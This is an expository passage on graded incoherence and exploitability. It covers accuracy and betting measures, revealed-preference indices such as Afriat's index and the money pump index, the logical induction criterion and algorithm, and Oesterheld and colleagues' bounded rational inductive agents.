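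De Bona and Staffel showed in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) that some ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. For many scores, including the Brier score, moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent prices makes an agent more accurate in every possible world. Molinari objects that most comparisons between agents aren't of this kind. Suppose Ann prices rain at 0.9 and no rain at 0.3, while Bob prices them at 0.5 and 0.55. Ann misses out on 0.02 of guaranteed accuracy and Bob on only about 0.001. But if it rains, Ann is more accurate, since her Brier score is 0.10 and Bob's is about 0.55, and lower scores are better.

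Molinari shows that, in terms of accuracy, Bob's position is better than Ann's only if missing out on less guaranteed accuracy is better in itself. He finds this plausible but has no conclusive argument for it. The measure tracks how much guaranteed accuracy an agent misses out on, not how accurate the agent is, since coherent forecasts can still be very inaccurate.

The accuracy and betting measures can also differ on which coherent prices are nearest. De Bona and Staffel note that no strictly proper score has the Manhattan distance as its matching distance. An agent that plans its updates to gain accuracy may therefore have to accept a larger capped loss. But if the agent only prices a set of claims of which exactly one is true, some updating plan is always good by both standards.

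### When moving towards coherence helps

Staffel argues that moving towards coherence can benefit an agent by making its probabilities more accurate and the agent less exploitable. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, agrees about accuracy but doubts that exploitability is a good measure of practical value.

His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time but prices both heads and tails at 0.2. The nearest coherent prices are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving halfway to them gives prices of 0.35 and 0.35, while moving halfway to the known chances, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.2 and 0.5. Both moves cut Joshua's neutral rate from 0.3 to 0.15, but his expected Brier score, given the known chances, is 0.545 after the first move and 0.41 after the second.

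Joshua's decisions can also get worse as he becomes less exploitable. Suppose he can choose between a safe option, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. At the real chances, the risky option pays 4.6 on average and the safe one pays 3.8. If he treats his price for heads as its probability, he chooses the risky option as long as that price is below 1/3. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 makes him switch to the worse option.

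Konek proposes to measure practical value by how much an agent loses on average when it acts on its probabilities. He considers choices between two options whose payoffs depend on whether a claim is true. Each choice has a threshold $t$, the probability at which the agent would switch from one option to the other. The average gives each threshold a weight $n(t)$, which can be larger, for example, for choices the agent is more likely to face. The result is always a strictly proper score. Every continuous, strictly proper accuracy score corresponds to some weights $m(t)$ in the same way. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score uses $1/(t(1-t))$, which gives the most weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

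Suppose an agent prices a claim at $x$ and its negation at $y$, with $x + y > 1$. Let

$$r = \frac{m(x)/n(x)}{m(y)/n(y)}.$$

Some small move towards coherence is sure to improve both accuracy and practical value exactly when

$$\frac{xy}{(1-x)(1-y)} > r \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{xy}{(1-x)(1-y)} > \frac{1}{r}.$$

When $x + y < 1$, the inequalities are reversed. If the agent uses the same score for both purposes, $r$ is 1 and the condition always holds. It also holds if one score is the Brier score and the other is the logarithmic or spherical score. It can fail if the agent uses the logarithmic score for one purpose and the spherical score for the other. For example, at prices of 0.9 and 0.2, the left side is 2.25 and $r$ or its inverse is about 2.35, so no move is sure to help in both ways.

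Konek has proved this only for a claim and its negation, and he leaves open why an agent's two scores should be similar enough to meet the condition. So there is no general guarantee yet that a less incoherent agent makes better decisions. Joshua's case suggests that an agent with good evidence should follow it rather than move toward the nearest coherent prices.

### Inconsistent purchases

Economists have developed measures of incoherence that don't require people to state probabilities, using records of what they bought and the prices at the time. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was no more expensive, economists infer that the shopper likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they infer that the shopper strictly prefers the first. The purchases are inconsistent if these inferred preferences form a cycle that includes at least one strict preference.

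Suppose apples cost 2 each and loaves of bread cost 1 each in the first week, and a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves for 10. In the second week apples cost 1 and loaves cost 4, and the shopper buys 3 apples and 3 loaves for 15. The second basket would have cost 9 in the first week, so the shopper seems to prefer the first basket. But the first basket would have cost 12 in the second week, so the shopper also seems to prefer the second.

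In 1973 the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index that measures how much slack would remove such contradictions. For a number $e$ between 0 and 1, we infer a preference only if the rejected basket cost at most $e$ times what the shopper spent. Afriat's index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ for which the purchases are consistent. In the example, the rejected basket cost 90% of the spending in the first week and 80% in the second. When $e$ is below 0.9, we no longer infer a preference from the first week, so the cycle breaks and the index is 0.9. A fully consistent shopper has an index of 1.

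Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the money pump index in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). It measures how much an exploiter could take from the shopper, as a share of what the shopper spent. For a cycle of baskets $x_1, \dots, x_m$ bought at prices $p_1, \dots, p_m$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_k p_k \cdot (x_k - x_{k+1})}{\sum_k p_k \cdot x_k},$$

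where $p_k \cdot x_k$ is the cost of basket $x_k$ at prices $p_k$, and $x_{m+1}$ is $x_1$ again. In the example, the shopper spent 1 more than the rejected basket cost in the first week and 3 more in the second. The total spending was 25, so the index is 4/25, or 16%.

The exploiter can collect this money if the two sets of prices keep alternating, the goods can be stored and the shopper always makes the same choices. It buys the second basket for 9 when apples are expensive and sells it to the shopper for 15 when bread is expensive, gaining 6. It buys the first basket for 12 when bread is expensive and sells it to the shopper for 10 when apples are expensive, losing 2. Its total profit is 4.

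Afriat's index depends on the step in a cycle where the consumer could have saved the smallest share of spending, while the money pump index adds up the possible savings across the whole cycle. If bread had cost 9 in the second week, Afriat's index would still be 0.9, but the money pump index would rise to 9/40, or 22.5%. Echenique, Lee and Shum applied their index to records of households' food purchases. They found many inconsistencies, but most would have yielded little money.

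### Finding the pump

A record of ten purchases can contain about 1.1 million cycles, and a record of twenty can contain about $3.5 \times 10^{17}$. Echenique, Lee and Shum summarised a shopper's inconsistency by the mean or median index over all the cycles. In a 2013 comment on their paper, Bart Smeulders, Laurens Cherchye and colleagues proved that computing either one is NP-hard. They recommended using the highest and lowest index instead, since both can be found in polynomial time.

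The highest value is easier to compute because it doesn't require listing all the cycles. To check whether any cycle has an index above 10%, a computer can take each inferred preference and subtract 10% of the shopper's spending on the purchase it was inferred from from the amount an exploiter would gain there. A cycle has an index above 10% exactly when its differences add up to more than zero. Standard methods for finding shortest paths can detect such a cycle efficiently, and repeating the check with other percentages narrows down the maximum. Smeulders and colleagues showed in a 2014 paper that Afriat's index can also be computed efficiently. With $n$ purchases, there are fewer than $n^2$ ratios at which an inference can disappear, so a computer only needs to test for consistency around those values.

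The difficulty of computing the mean and median therefore doesn't protect the shopper, because an exploiter needs only one good cycle and can find the one with the highest return in polynomial time. This is easier than finding a Dutch book against prices on logically related claims. The exploiter's main difficulty is getting information, since past purchases help it only if they predict what the shopper will do next.

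An exploiter can efficiently find the most profitable cycle in a long record of purchases, but a shopper who wants to correct the inconsistencies may have no efficient way to find the smallest set of purchases to change. The size of that set follows from the Houtman–Maks index, which the 2014 paper also covers and which is based on the largest set of purchases that are consistent with each other. Smeulders and colleagues proved that computing this index is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonably close approximation.

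## Logical induction and polynomial-time traders

An exploiter may be unable to find the bets that would give it a sure profit, such as bets on a remote digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) includes this limit in its standard for judging an agent. The agent posts prices for mathematical claims every day, forever, and revises them as it computes more. It meets the standard if no exploiter that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it at limited risk. Each exploiter may still win a large but finite amount in total.

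The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had already called for a weaker version of the Dutch book test. Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a precise version and proved that a computer program can satisfy it.

### Prices, proofs and traders

On day $n$, the agent posts a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\varphi$ of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Anyone can buy or sell bets on $\varphi$, called shares, at that price. The market is the sequence of these daily prices.

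A second program, the deductive process, publishes a list of theorems. The list is finite on any given day, and the program never removes a theorem from it. In the standard example, the list on day $n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

Traders need a way to value shares in unsettled claims. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day $n$ if it makes every theorem published so far true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, "43 × 37 = 1591" and "1591 is prime" can both be true in a plausible world until the deductive process publishes theorems that rule this out. Garber's proposal covered only the connections that come from words like "and", "or" and "not", while here the deductive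 process adds the others over time.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if it writes the formula for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. One simple strategy compares the price of $\varphi$ with the price of "not not $\varphi$". If they differ by 0.1, it buys 0.1 shares of the cheaper one and sells 0.1 shares of the other.

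The number of shares a trader buys or sells must change continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence $\chi$ states that its own price today is below 0.5. A trader should buy $\chi$ when its price is below 0.5, because $\chi$ is then true, and sell it otherwise. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, the agent would have no safe price. If its orders must change continuously, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

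If a trader buys $t_i(\varphi)$ shares of $\varphi$ on day $i$ (with negative numbers for sales), its net worth on day $n$ according to a world $W$ is

$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi} t_i(\varphi)\,[W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)],$$

where $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true in $W$ and 0 otherwise. This is the exploiter's side of de Finetti's game, added up over days. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

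For instance, suppose the agent prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 0.5 every day and a trader buys one share daily. If the deductive process publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5 by then. After that it gains 0.5 every day in all plausible worlds, so it exploits the market.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a given deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it. An agent with such a market is called a logical inductor.

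The criterion is weaker than de Finetti's in two ways, because it doesn't count exploiters that need more than polynomial time and it allows any finite loss. It is stricter in another way, because a Dutch book has to make a profit in every possible world, whereas a trader counts as exploiting the market even if its profits are unlimited only in some plausible worlds and it never collects them.

### A trader that buys both sides

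Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is a 7. Consider a trader that buys one share of $\varphi$ and one share of "not $\varphi$" every day that their prices add up to less than 0.95. To keep its orders continuous, the trader buys smaller amounts as the sum rises from 0.95 to 0.96, and it buys nothing above 0.96.

If the prices are 0.05 and 0.85, the trader pays 0.90 for the pair. Exactly one of the two shares is worth 1 in every plausible world, because plausible worlds respect the meaning of "not", so the trader is ahead by 0.10 at once without needing to know anything about π. If the prices add up to 0.955, it buys half a pair for 0.4775, which is worth 0.50. It never loses money in any plausible world, and after $k$ days with a sum below 0.95 it has gained at least $0.05k$ in all of them.

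If there were infinitely many such days, the trader's gains would grow without bound and it would exploit the market. The trader is efficient because it only writes the same short formula every day. A logical inductor can therefore underprice the pair by this much on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any other threshold below 1, and a trader that sells both shares gives the corresponding result for sums above 1, so the sum must converge to 1.

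The trader must be more careful when the connection between the claims is hard to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the agent prices the three possible outputs for input $n$ at a total of 0.94. Until the deductive process proves that one of the three is right, all three are false in some plausible worlds, so a trader that bought the set could lose 0.94. If it bought a new set every day, its losses might have no limit. It therefore buys one set and waits for the proof before buying another. It misses many opportunities while it waits, but if the agent underprices the set this way infinitely often, the trader still gains 0.06 infinitely many times.

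None of this sets a date by which the gap must close. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that satisfies the criterion still does after any change to its prices on finitely many days. We could set the prices of both $\varphi$ and "not $\varphi$" to 0 for the first billion days. The trader would gain a billion, which is finite, and the agent would still be a logical inductor. So no finite record of prices can show that an agent violates the criterion.

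### Constructing the prices

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* sets each day's prices by anticipating what the traders will do. It has three parts.

The first finds prices at which a given trader cannot gain. With one sentence, it only has to find the price at which the trader's continuous order crosses from buying to selling. With several sentences, an order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so it has to find all the prices together. Consider a rule that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, and neither kind of trade can make money in any world.

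The exact prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down, so the algorithm searches lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ in any world. These gains add up to less than 1 over all days.

The second part gives each trader a budget. With a budget of $b$, the algorithm scales down a trader's orders whenever they could put the trader more than $b$ in debt in some plausible world, and stops the trader once it has lost $b$. A trader that would never have lost that much trades as before. Any trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so some budget is large enough not to affect it.

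The third part combines all efficient traders into one. No general procedure can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every possible polynomial time limit and ignores any program that overruns its limit. This gives a numbered list that includes every efficient trader. Trader $k$ joins the pool on day $k$, with a separate copy for each budget $b = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and the algorithm multiplies the orders of each copy by $2^{-k-b}$. The copies can lose at most

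$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$$

between them. If any single trader exploited the market, its scaled-down gains would still be unlimited, and the losses of the others could not cancel them. The pool would therefore exploit the market too.

Each day, the algorithm computes the pool's strategy and uses the first part to set prices against it. The pool's total gain never reaches 1, so the pool doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

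These figures also limit how much a trader can win from this particular algorithm. In any plausible world, the pool's net worth is below 1 and the other copies have lost at most 2, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ can gain less than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$. The trader that buys both sides never risks anything, so a budget of 1 is enough for it. It gains at least 0.05 on each day when the prices add up to less than 0.95, so there can be at most $120 \times 2^k$ such days after it joins the pool. If it is number 100 on the list, that is about $1.5 \times 10^{32}$ days, which could be spread over any length of time.

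### Coherence, patterns and digits of π

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about unproved mathematics. They designed the algorithm to have only two of these, being computable and being impossible to exploit in practice. Ten more follow from the logical induction criterion, although several hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly.

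The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one forever. The trader must never own more than one share, because if it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, its possible losses along the way would be unlimited even if it profited on each round.

The prices are coherent in the limit. Provable claims converge to 1, disprovable ones to 0, and the rest to values that obey the rules of probability. Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself, because an agent could price two contradictory claims at 1 each until a proof settles them and still have it. Abram Demski had already published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012.

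The main advance is that the prices reflect patterns before anyone proves the individual claims. Suppose a short program writes out a list of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$, and the shortest proof of $\varphi_n$ has $10^n$ characters. The deductive process in the standard example won't output $\varphi_n$ until day $10^n$. But the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ must converge to 1 as $n$ grows. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever that price was below, say, 0.95, wait for the proof, collect the profit and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

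The same goes for relationships between claims. If a list is made up of groups of seven claims, and exactly three in each group are true, the seven prices in a group come to add up to 3, even while the agent doesn't know which three are true.

For claims with no usable pattern, prices converge to the frequency with which the claims are true. Take the claims that the digits of π at certain positions are 7s, and let the positions grow so fast that no efficient trader can compute the digits in time. Assume that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out positions where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. The price of the $n$th claim on day $n$ then converges to 0.1. If it kept falling to 0.08, a trader could buy at that price and gain about 0.02 per share on average. Applying the theorem about unpredictable sequences to π requires assuming that its digits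 are this unpredictable, which nobody has proved.

This answers part of Savage's problem, because a logical inductor can post a price of 0.1 on a particular value of the digit while the digit is too hard to compute, and later move the price to 0 or 1.

Prices can be reasonable and still look badly calibrated. Suppose claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each cluster is assigned a different remote digit of π. All the claims in a cluster are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is sensible for each claim. But if the cluster of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90% of all the claims so far are true, and if the next cluster is false, the share falls to 10% or less. Garrabrant and colleagues can therefore guarantee ordinary calibration only when the frequency of true claims converges, or when the agent can learn whether earlier claims were true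 before it prices the next one.

A logical inductor also learns to estimate its own prices accurately. Its current price for a claim comes to match the price it expects to post later, and its estimate for the claim, conditional on the later price being above 0.95, comes to be at least about 0.95. These self-estimates avoid contradiction because traders see prices with only limited precision. The price of a sentence like $\chi$, which says that its own price is below 0.5, ends up very close to 0.5.

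### Exploiting the limit prices

Prices that never change don't satisfy the logical induction criterion. This would be true even if we knew the limit of every price and posted those limits from the first day, although the limits are coherent and give every theorem a price of 1.

An infinite string of bits that the axioms don't mention shows why. The theory can't prove or disprove any claim about how the string begins. There are $2^m$ possibilities for the first $m$ bits, and coherent prices for them add up to 1, so at least one costs no more than $2^{-m}$. A trader goes through all the possible beginnings, shorter ones first. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends 1 on the next beginning. Because prices never change, it gets its money back each time and never risks more than 1. At least one of the 1,024 possibilities for the first ten bits costs at most 1/1,024,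 so the trader eventually buys at least 1,024 shares of it. In a plausible world where the string begins that way, the trader is then ahead by at least 1,023. Its possible gains grow without limit as the beginnings get longer, so it exploits the market.

If the fixed prices are incoherent instead, a trader can exploit the incoherence again every day.

Some researchers conclude from this that the criterion is too strong, since it rejects the prices that a logical inductor approaches. Others find the result puzzling but not damaging. The trader sells every holding for what it paid, so it never makes money. It counts as exploiting the market only because the definition includes the value that its shares would have, for one day, in a world that nobody can confirm. The result therefore reflects the strictness of the definition more than any defect in the limit prices.

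One possible repair is to count only gains in sets of worlds with positive probability. Another is to require that a trader's net worth grow without limit in some world, instead of jumping up now and then. The second repair probably doesn't help. A trader could choose claims one at a time so that, for every $n$, a share in the conjunction of the first $n$ claims costs at most $2^{-n}$, and buy one share in each conjunction. It would spend at most 1 in total, and the value of its shares would grow without limit in a world where all the claims are true.

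Another proposal is to judge a method for setting prices by whether it works for every deductive process. The original criterion considers one deductive process at a time, so an agent could satisfy it without learning, by tailoring its prices to theorems it knew in advance. The algorithm already meets the stronger requirement, since it takes any deductive process as input. Supporters of the proposal also report that one weaker criterion, which allows constant prices, becomes equivalent to the original once a method has to succeed for every deductive process. If so, the dispute over constant prices matters much less. But they have described this result only informally, from memory and without a written proof, so it is weak support for the proposal.

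### Logic and the choice of axioms

The trader that buys both sides makes money because exactly one of $\varphi$ and "not $\varphi$" is true in every plausible world. The definition of a plausible world assumes this rule of classical logic, so the criterion can't serve as an independent argument for classical logic. A recent variant uses intuitionistic logic, in which "$\varphi$ or not $\varphi$" is not automatically true. In that variant, the prices of a claim and its negation don't have to add up to 1 unless the agent supposes that one of the two must hold.

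Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, also object that logical induction ignores the structure of claims about "some" and "every" number. They add that it depends on a chosen set of axioms without explaining why an agent should trust them, and that it doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

The first objection is partly right. Plausible worlds treat "some number has property F" as a single unit, with no built-in connection to "3 has property F". But the deductive process will eventually output the theorem that the second implies the first, and the limit prices are consistent with it. In 1964, the logician Haim Gaifman proposed a further condition, that the price of "every number has property F" should approach 1 as the agent confirms more and more cases. Logical induction doesn't guarantee this. If the axioms can't prove that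 the slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, even though it does, a logical inductor becomes confident about each new input, but its price for the general claim stays below 1 forever. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because no computable method can satisfy Gaifman's condition and also be coherent in the limit.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a market in which traders pay to play a game about each claim. Take the false claim that some number $x$ is at least as large as every number $y$. Checking all numbers up to a limit would settle bets on this claim incorrectly, because the claim is true for every limit, with $x$ as the limit itself. In the game, one player first names a finite set of candidates for $x$. The opponent then names values of $y$ and wins if one is larger than all the candidates. Every game ends with a statement that a computer can check. The drawback is that the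 price measures what traders will pay to play, which may differ from their probability that the claim is true.

The criterion at least keeps an agent open to theories stronger than the axioms it starts with. If those axioms can't disprove a claim, the claim's limit price stays above 0. Otherwise a trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on, spending at most 1 in total on an unlimited number of shares that might all pay out. A similar result covers theories with infinitely many axioms. For example, an agent that starts from weaker axioms gives positive probability to all the axioms of standard set theory being true together, provided they are consistent. But this doesn't explain why the agent should trust its starting axioms, so it doesn't answer the second objection.

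As for the third, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the basic claims could be about anything a computer can record, such as the pixels in a webcam video. A logical inductor could then look for patterns in the video as well as in mathematics. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that the inductor performs something like empirical induction, but object that it still does not use the structure of general claims.

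### Convergence and running time

No logical inductor can have a computable schedule for how fast its prices for theorems approach 1. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any sentence $\varphi$ is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price of $\varphi$ ever misses the schedule. If $\varphi$ is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its limit price is below 1, so its price eventually misses the schedule. But Church and Turing showed that no procedure can decide provability for axioms strong enough to describe computer programs, so there is no such rule.

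This doesn't rule out useful rates for narrower sets of claims. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor computes each day and how fast its prices converge, but they leave the details to future work. Until that trade-off is worked out, the criterion gives no reason to trust any particular price on a given day.

The algorithm is also too slow to be practical. "Logical Induction" calls its running time "abysmal" but gives no figure, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. To test one list of prices for 30 sentences, the algorithm may have to check the pool's gains in $2^{30}$ worlds, or about a billion. Even if prices were limited to whole cents, there would be around $10^{60}$ lists to try.

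They reply that they intend logical induction as a theoretical ideal, like Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, which weighs all computable hypotheses, but practical methods that combine many predictors share its basic idea. They suggest trying a similarly practical version of logical induction, with a small collection of very fast traders, a narrow subject and standard optimisation methods to find approximately stable prices. They leave open whether this would work.

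The algorithm also leaves the rest of Savage's problem unsolved, which is how to account for the computation that thinking requires. It has no way to determine whether a digit is worth computing, or to direct computation to the digit that matters. Every day it has to simulate all the traders in its pool and then search for prices that keep them from exploiting it, so it needs far more computation than they do.

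## Bounded inductive agents and the compute a defender needs

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that, unlike the logical induction algorithm, needs only slightly more computation than its rivals. The theory also provides a way to evaluate the agent's choices, not only its probabilities.

In each round, the agent picks one of a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't require those rewards to have definite values.

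An agent can choose badly if it simply uses a logical inductor to estimate the reward of each option, on the condition that the agent takes it, and then takes the option with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent can take either 5 or 10 dollars each day. A trader with most of the market's money can use conditional bets to keep the estimated reward for taking 10 close to zero. The agent then takes 5, so the bets on taking 10 are called off, and the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Making the agent occasionally try every option at random would expose the false estimate, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on having a source of randomness.

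### Estimates, promises and tests

In round $t$, the agent chooses an option and states an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it will get. A hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues judge the agent against a given set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit.

The agent has to meet two requirements. The first is that it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If $r_t$ is the actual reward, then

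$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\le T}(e_t - r_t)$$

must not stay above any positive number, or keep returning above it, as $T$ grows.

The second requirement concerns hypotheses whose promised reward exceeds the agent's estimate. The agent rejects a hypothesis in each round where $h_t > e_t$. It may reject a hypothesis finitely many times without justification. If it rejects one infinitely often, it must also test it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of $r_t - h_t$ over the test rounds so far, and this record must tend to $-\infty$ along the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. An agent that meets both requirements for every hypothesis in the set is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

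Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, since an agent can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0 and avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1.

Hypotheses promise rewards because comparing them by average reward can mislead. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent's reward is the number it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number, and another recommends the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one. If the agent mostly tests the first hypothesis in rounds where every number is below 1/2, the second will seem better. But if the first hypothesis always promises the largest number on offer, its record is zero no matter which rounds the agent tests it in.

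### A digit of π or a sure payment

Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take either a known payment $x_t$ or an option that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory only tells the agent to compute the digit, as Savage complained. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it should take the payment when $x_t$ is above 0.5 and the option when it is below.

One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises $x_t$. Its record is zero on any set of tests, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least $x_t$ from some round on.

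Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Over 10,000 tests, the rewards add up to about 5,000 and the promises to 4,900, so the record is about +100, give or take 50. It keeps growing with more tests, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. (A promise of exactly 0.5 wouldn't work, because the record would wander above and below zero.)

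The agent's estimates must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 0.5 and $x_t$. Since it can't overestimate, its rewards must keep up with these estimates on average. Without a way to predict the digits, it can do this only by making the right choice in nearly every round.

The digits must be unpredictable to a program with the agent's running time, not just to the hypotheses. Otherwise the agent could test the second hypothesis only when the digit was 0 and then reject it for its bad record.

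### An offer that pays only if refused

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for 1 dollar each. The buyer can buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put 3 dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer picks contains 0.75 dollars on average, so the buyer loses an average of 0.25 dollars.

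Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying a box, because the choice can't affect what is already inside. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer must think at least one has a 50% or higher chance of containing it, and is therefore worth at least 1.50. The seller can also make the loss certain by offering beforehand to cancel the sale for 0.20. A buyer who expects to follow causal decision theory, and so to lose 0.25 on average, will pay the 0.20.

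The 2023 paper uses a simpler version. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payment on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth would know its own choice. If that choice were the sure payment, the other option would pay 1, so the agent would take that instead. If it were the other option, that option would pay 0, so the agent would take the sure payment instead. Therefore, no agent can be logically omniscient and also choose the best option here.

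A BRIA avoids this difficulty. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent's average reward must reach at least 0.5. The other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure payment in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Many researchers in machine learning would instead judge the agent by its regret, which is how much more the best hypothesis would have earned than the agent did. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean minimising rewards. Suppose the agent takes the first of two options with probability $p$. The first pays $1/4 + p/2$, and the second always pays $p/4$ more than the first. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75, but its regret is 0.25 because the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second earns only 0.25 but has no regret,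 because both options then pay the same.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero, and it bids the smaller of its promised reward and its balance. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

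For example, suppose one hypothesis promises 0.9 but has only 0.2 in its account, while another promises 0.6 and has 3. The first can bid only 0.2, so the second wins with a bid of 0.6. If the reward is 0.5, the winner's balance falls to 2.9. A hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money and stops winning.

Each account also receives an allowance, since otherwise no hypothesis could make a first bid. For example, hypothesis number $i$ can receive $1/(n i^2)$ in each round $n$ after round $i$, and nothing before. Other formulas work as long as each hypothesis's total allowance grows without bound over time and the average paid per round to all hypotheses combined shrinks to zero.

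The auction meets the first requirement because a hypothesis never bids more than it has, so no balance becomes negative. When the agent overestimates, the winner's account covers the difference. Apart from past rewards above the winning bids, the accounts gain money only from the allowances, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With the formula above, the total allowance is at most about 24 over the first million rounds.

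For the second requirement, suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often. In each of those rounds, the hypothesis's balance must have been smaller than its promise, or it would have bid more than the winner. Its balance was therefore below 1, even though its total allowance grows without limit. It must have lost the rest by winning auctions and delivering less than it promised, so its record falls without limit.

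The allowances also affect how fast the agent learns. Suppose hypothesis 1 bids and delivers 0.4 in every round, while hypothesis 10 could deliver 0.5. With the formula above, hypothesis 10 needs about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ rounds to accumulate 0.4 and win its first auction. If the allowance were $1/(\sqrt{n}\, i^2)$, it would need only about 540 rounds, but the cap on total overestimation over a million rounds would rise from 24 to about 3,300. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld said that generous allowances help the agent find good hypotheses sooner but also fund more bad ones.

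A BRIA can't completely stop funding hypotheses that have done badly, because a good one may have had bad luck at first. It can test a hypothesis only by doing what the hypothesis recommends, so it may repeat a disastrous choice forever, though less and less often. Testing does less harm in logical induction, where a new trader with very little money barely moves the prices.

### Upper and lower bounds on compute

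Suppose each hypothesis takes $O(g(t))$ time in round $t$, where the constant factor can differ between hypotheses and $g(t)$ grows at least as fast as $\log t$. If a program can list the hypotheses, then some BRIA covers them all and runs in $O(g(t)q(t))$ time. Here $q$ can be any function that grows without bound, however slowly, as long as the agent can compute it in $O(g(t))$ time.

The proof works because the agent can ignore a hypothesis until the hypothesis receives its first allowance. Each hypothesis's total allowance only has to grow without limit eventually, so the agent can admit hypotheses to the auction as slowly as it likes. Running the admitted hypotheses in round $t$ takes at most $g(t)$ multiplied by the number of hypotheses and their largest constant. Finding the highest bid and updating the accounts adds little. The agent keeps the extra factor multiplying $g(t)$ below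 $q(t)$ by admitting hypotheses slowly enough and waiting longer for those with large constants. For example, if $q(t)$ is $\log_2 \log_2 t$ and all the constants are 1, the agent can run four hypotheses after a million rounds and eight after $10^{100}$.

Under mild conditions, no BRIA that covers every hypothesis running in $O(g(t))$ can itself run in $O(g(t))$. This lower bound holds if, in infinitely many rounds, the agent has at least two options and estimates a reward below 1. These conditions rule out trivial cases, such as an agent that always receives the maximum reward.

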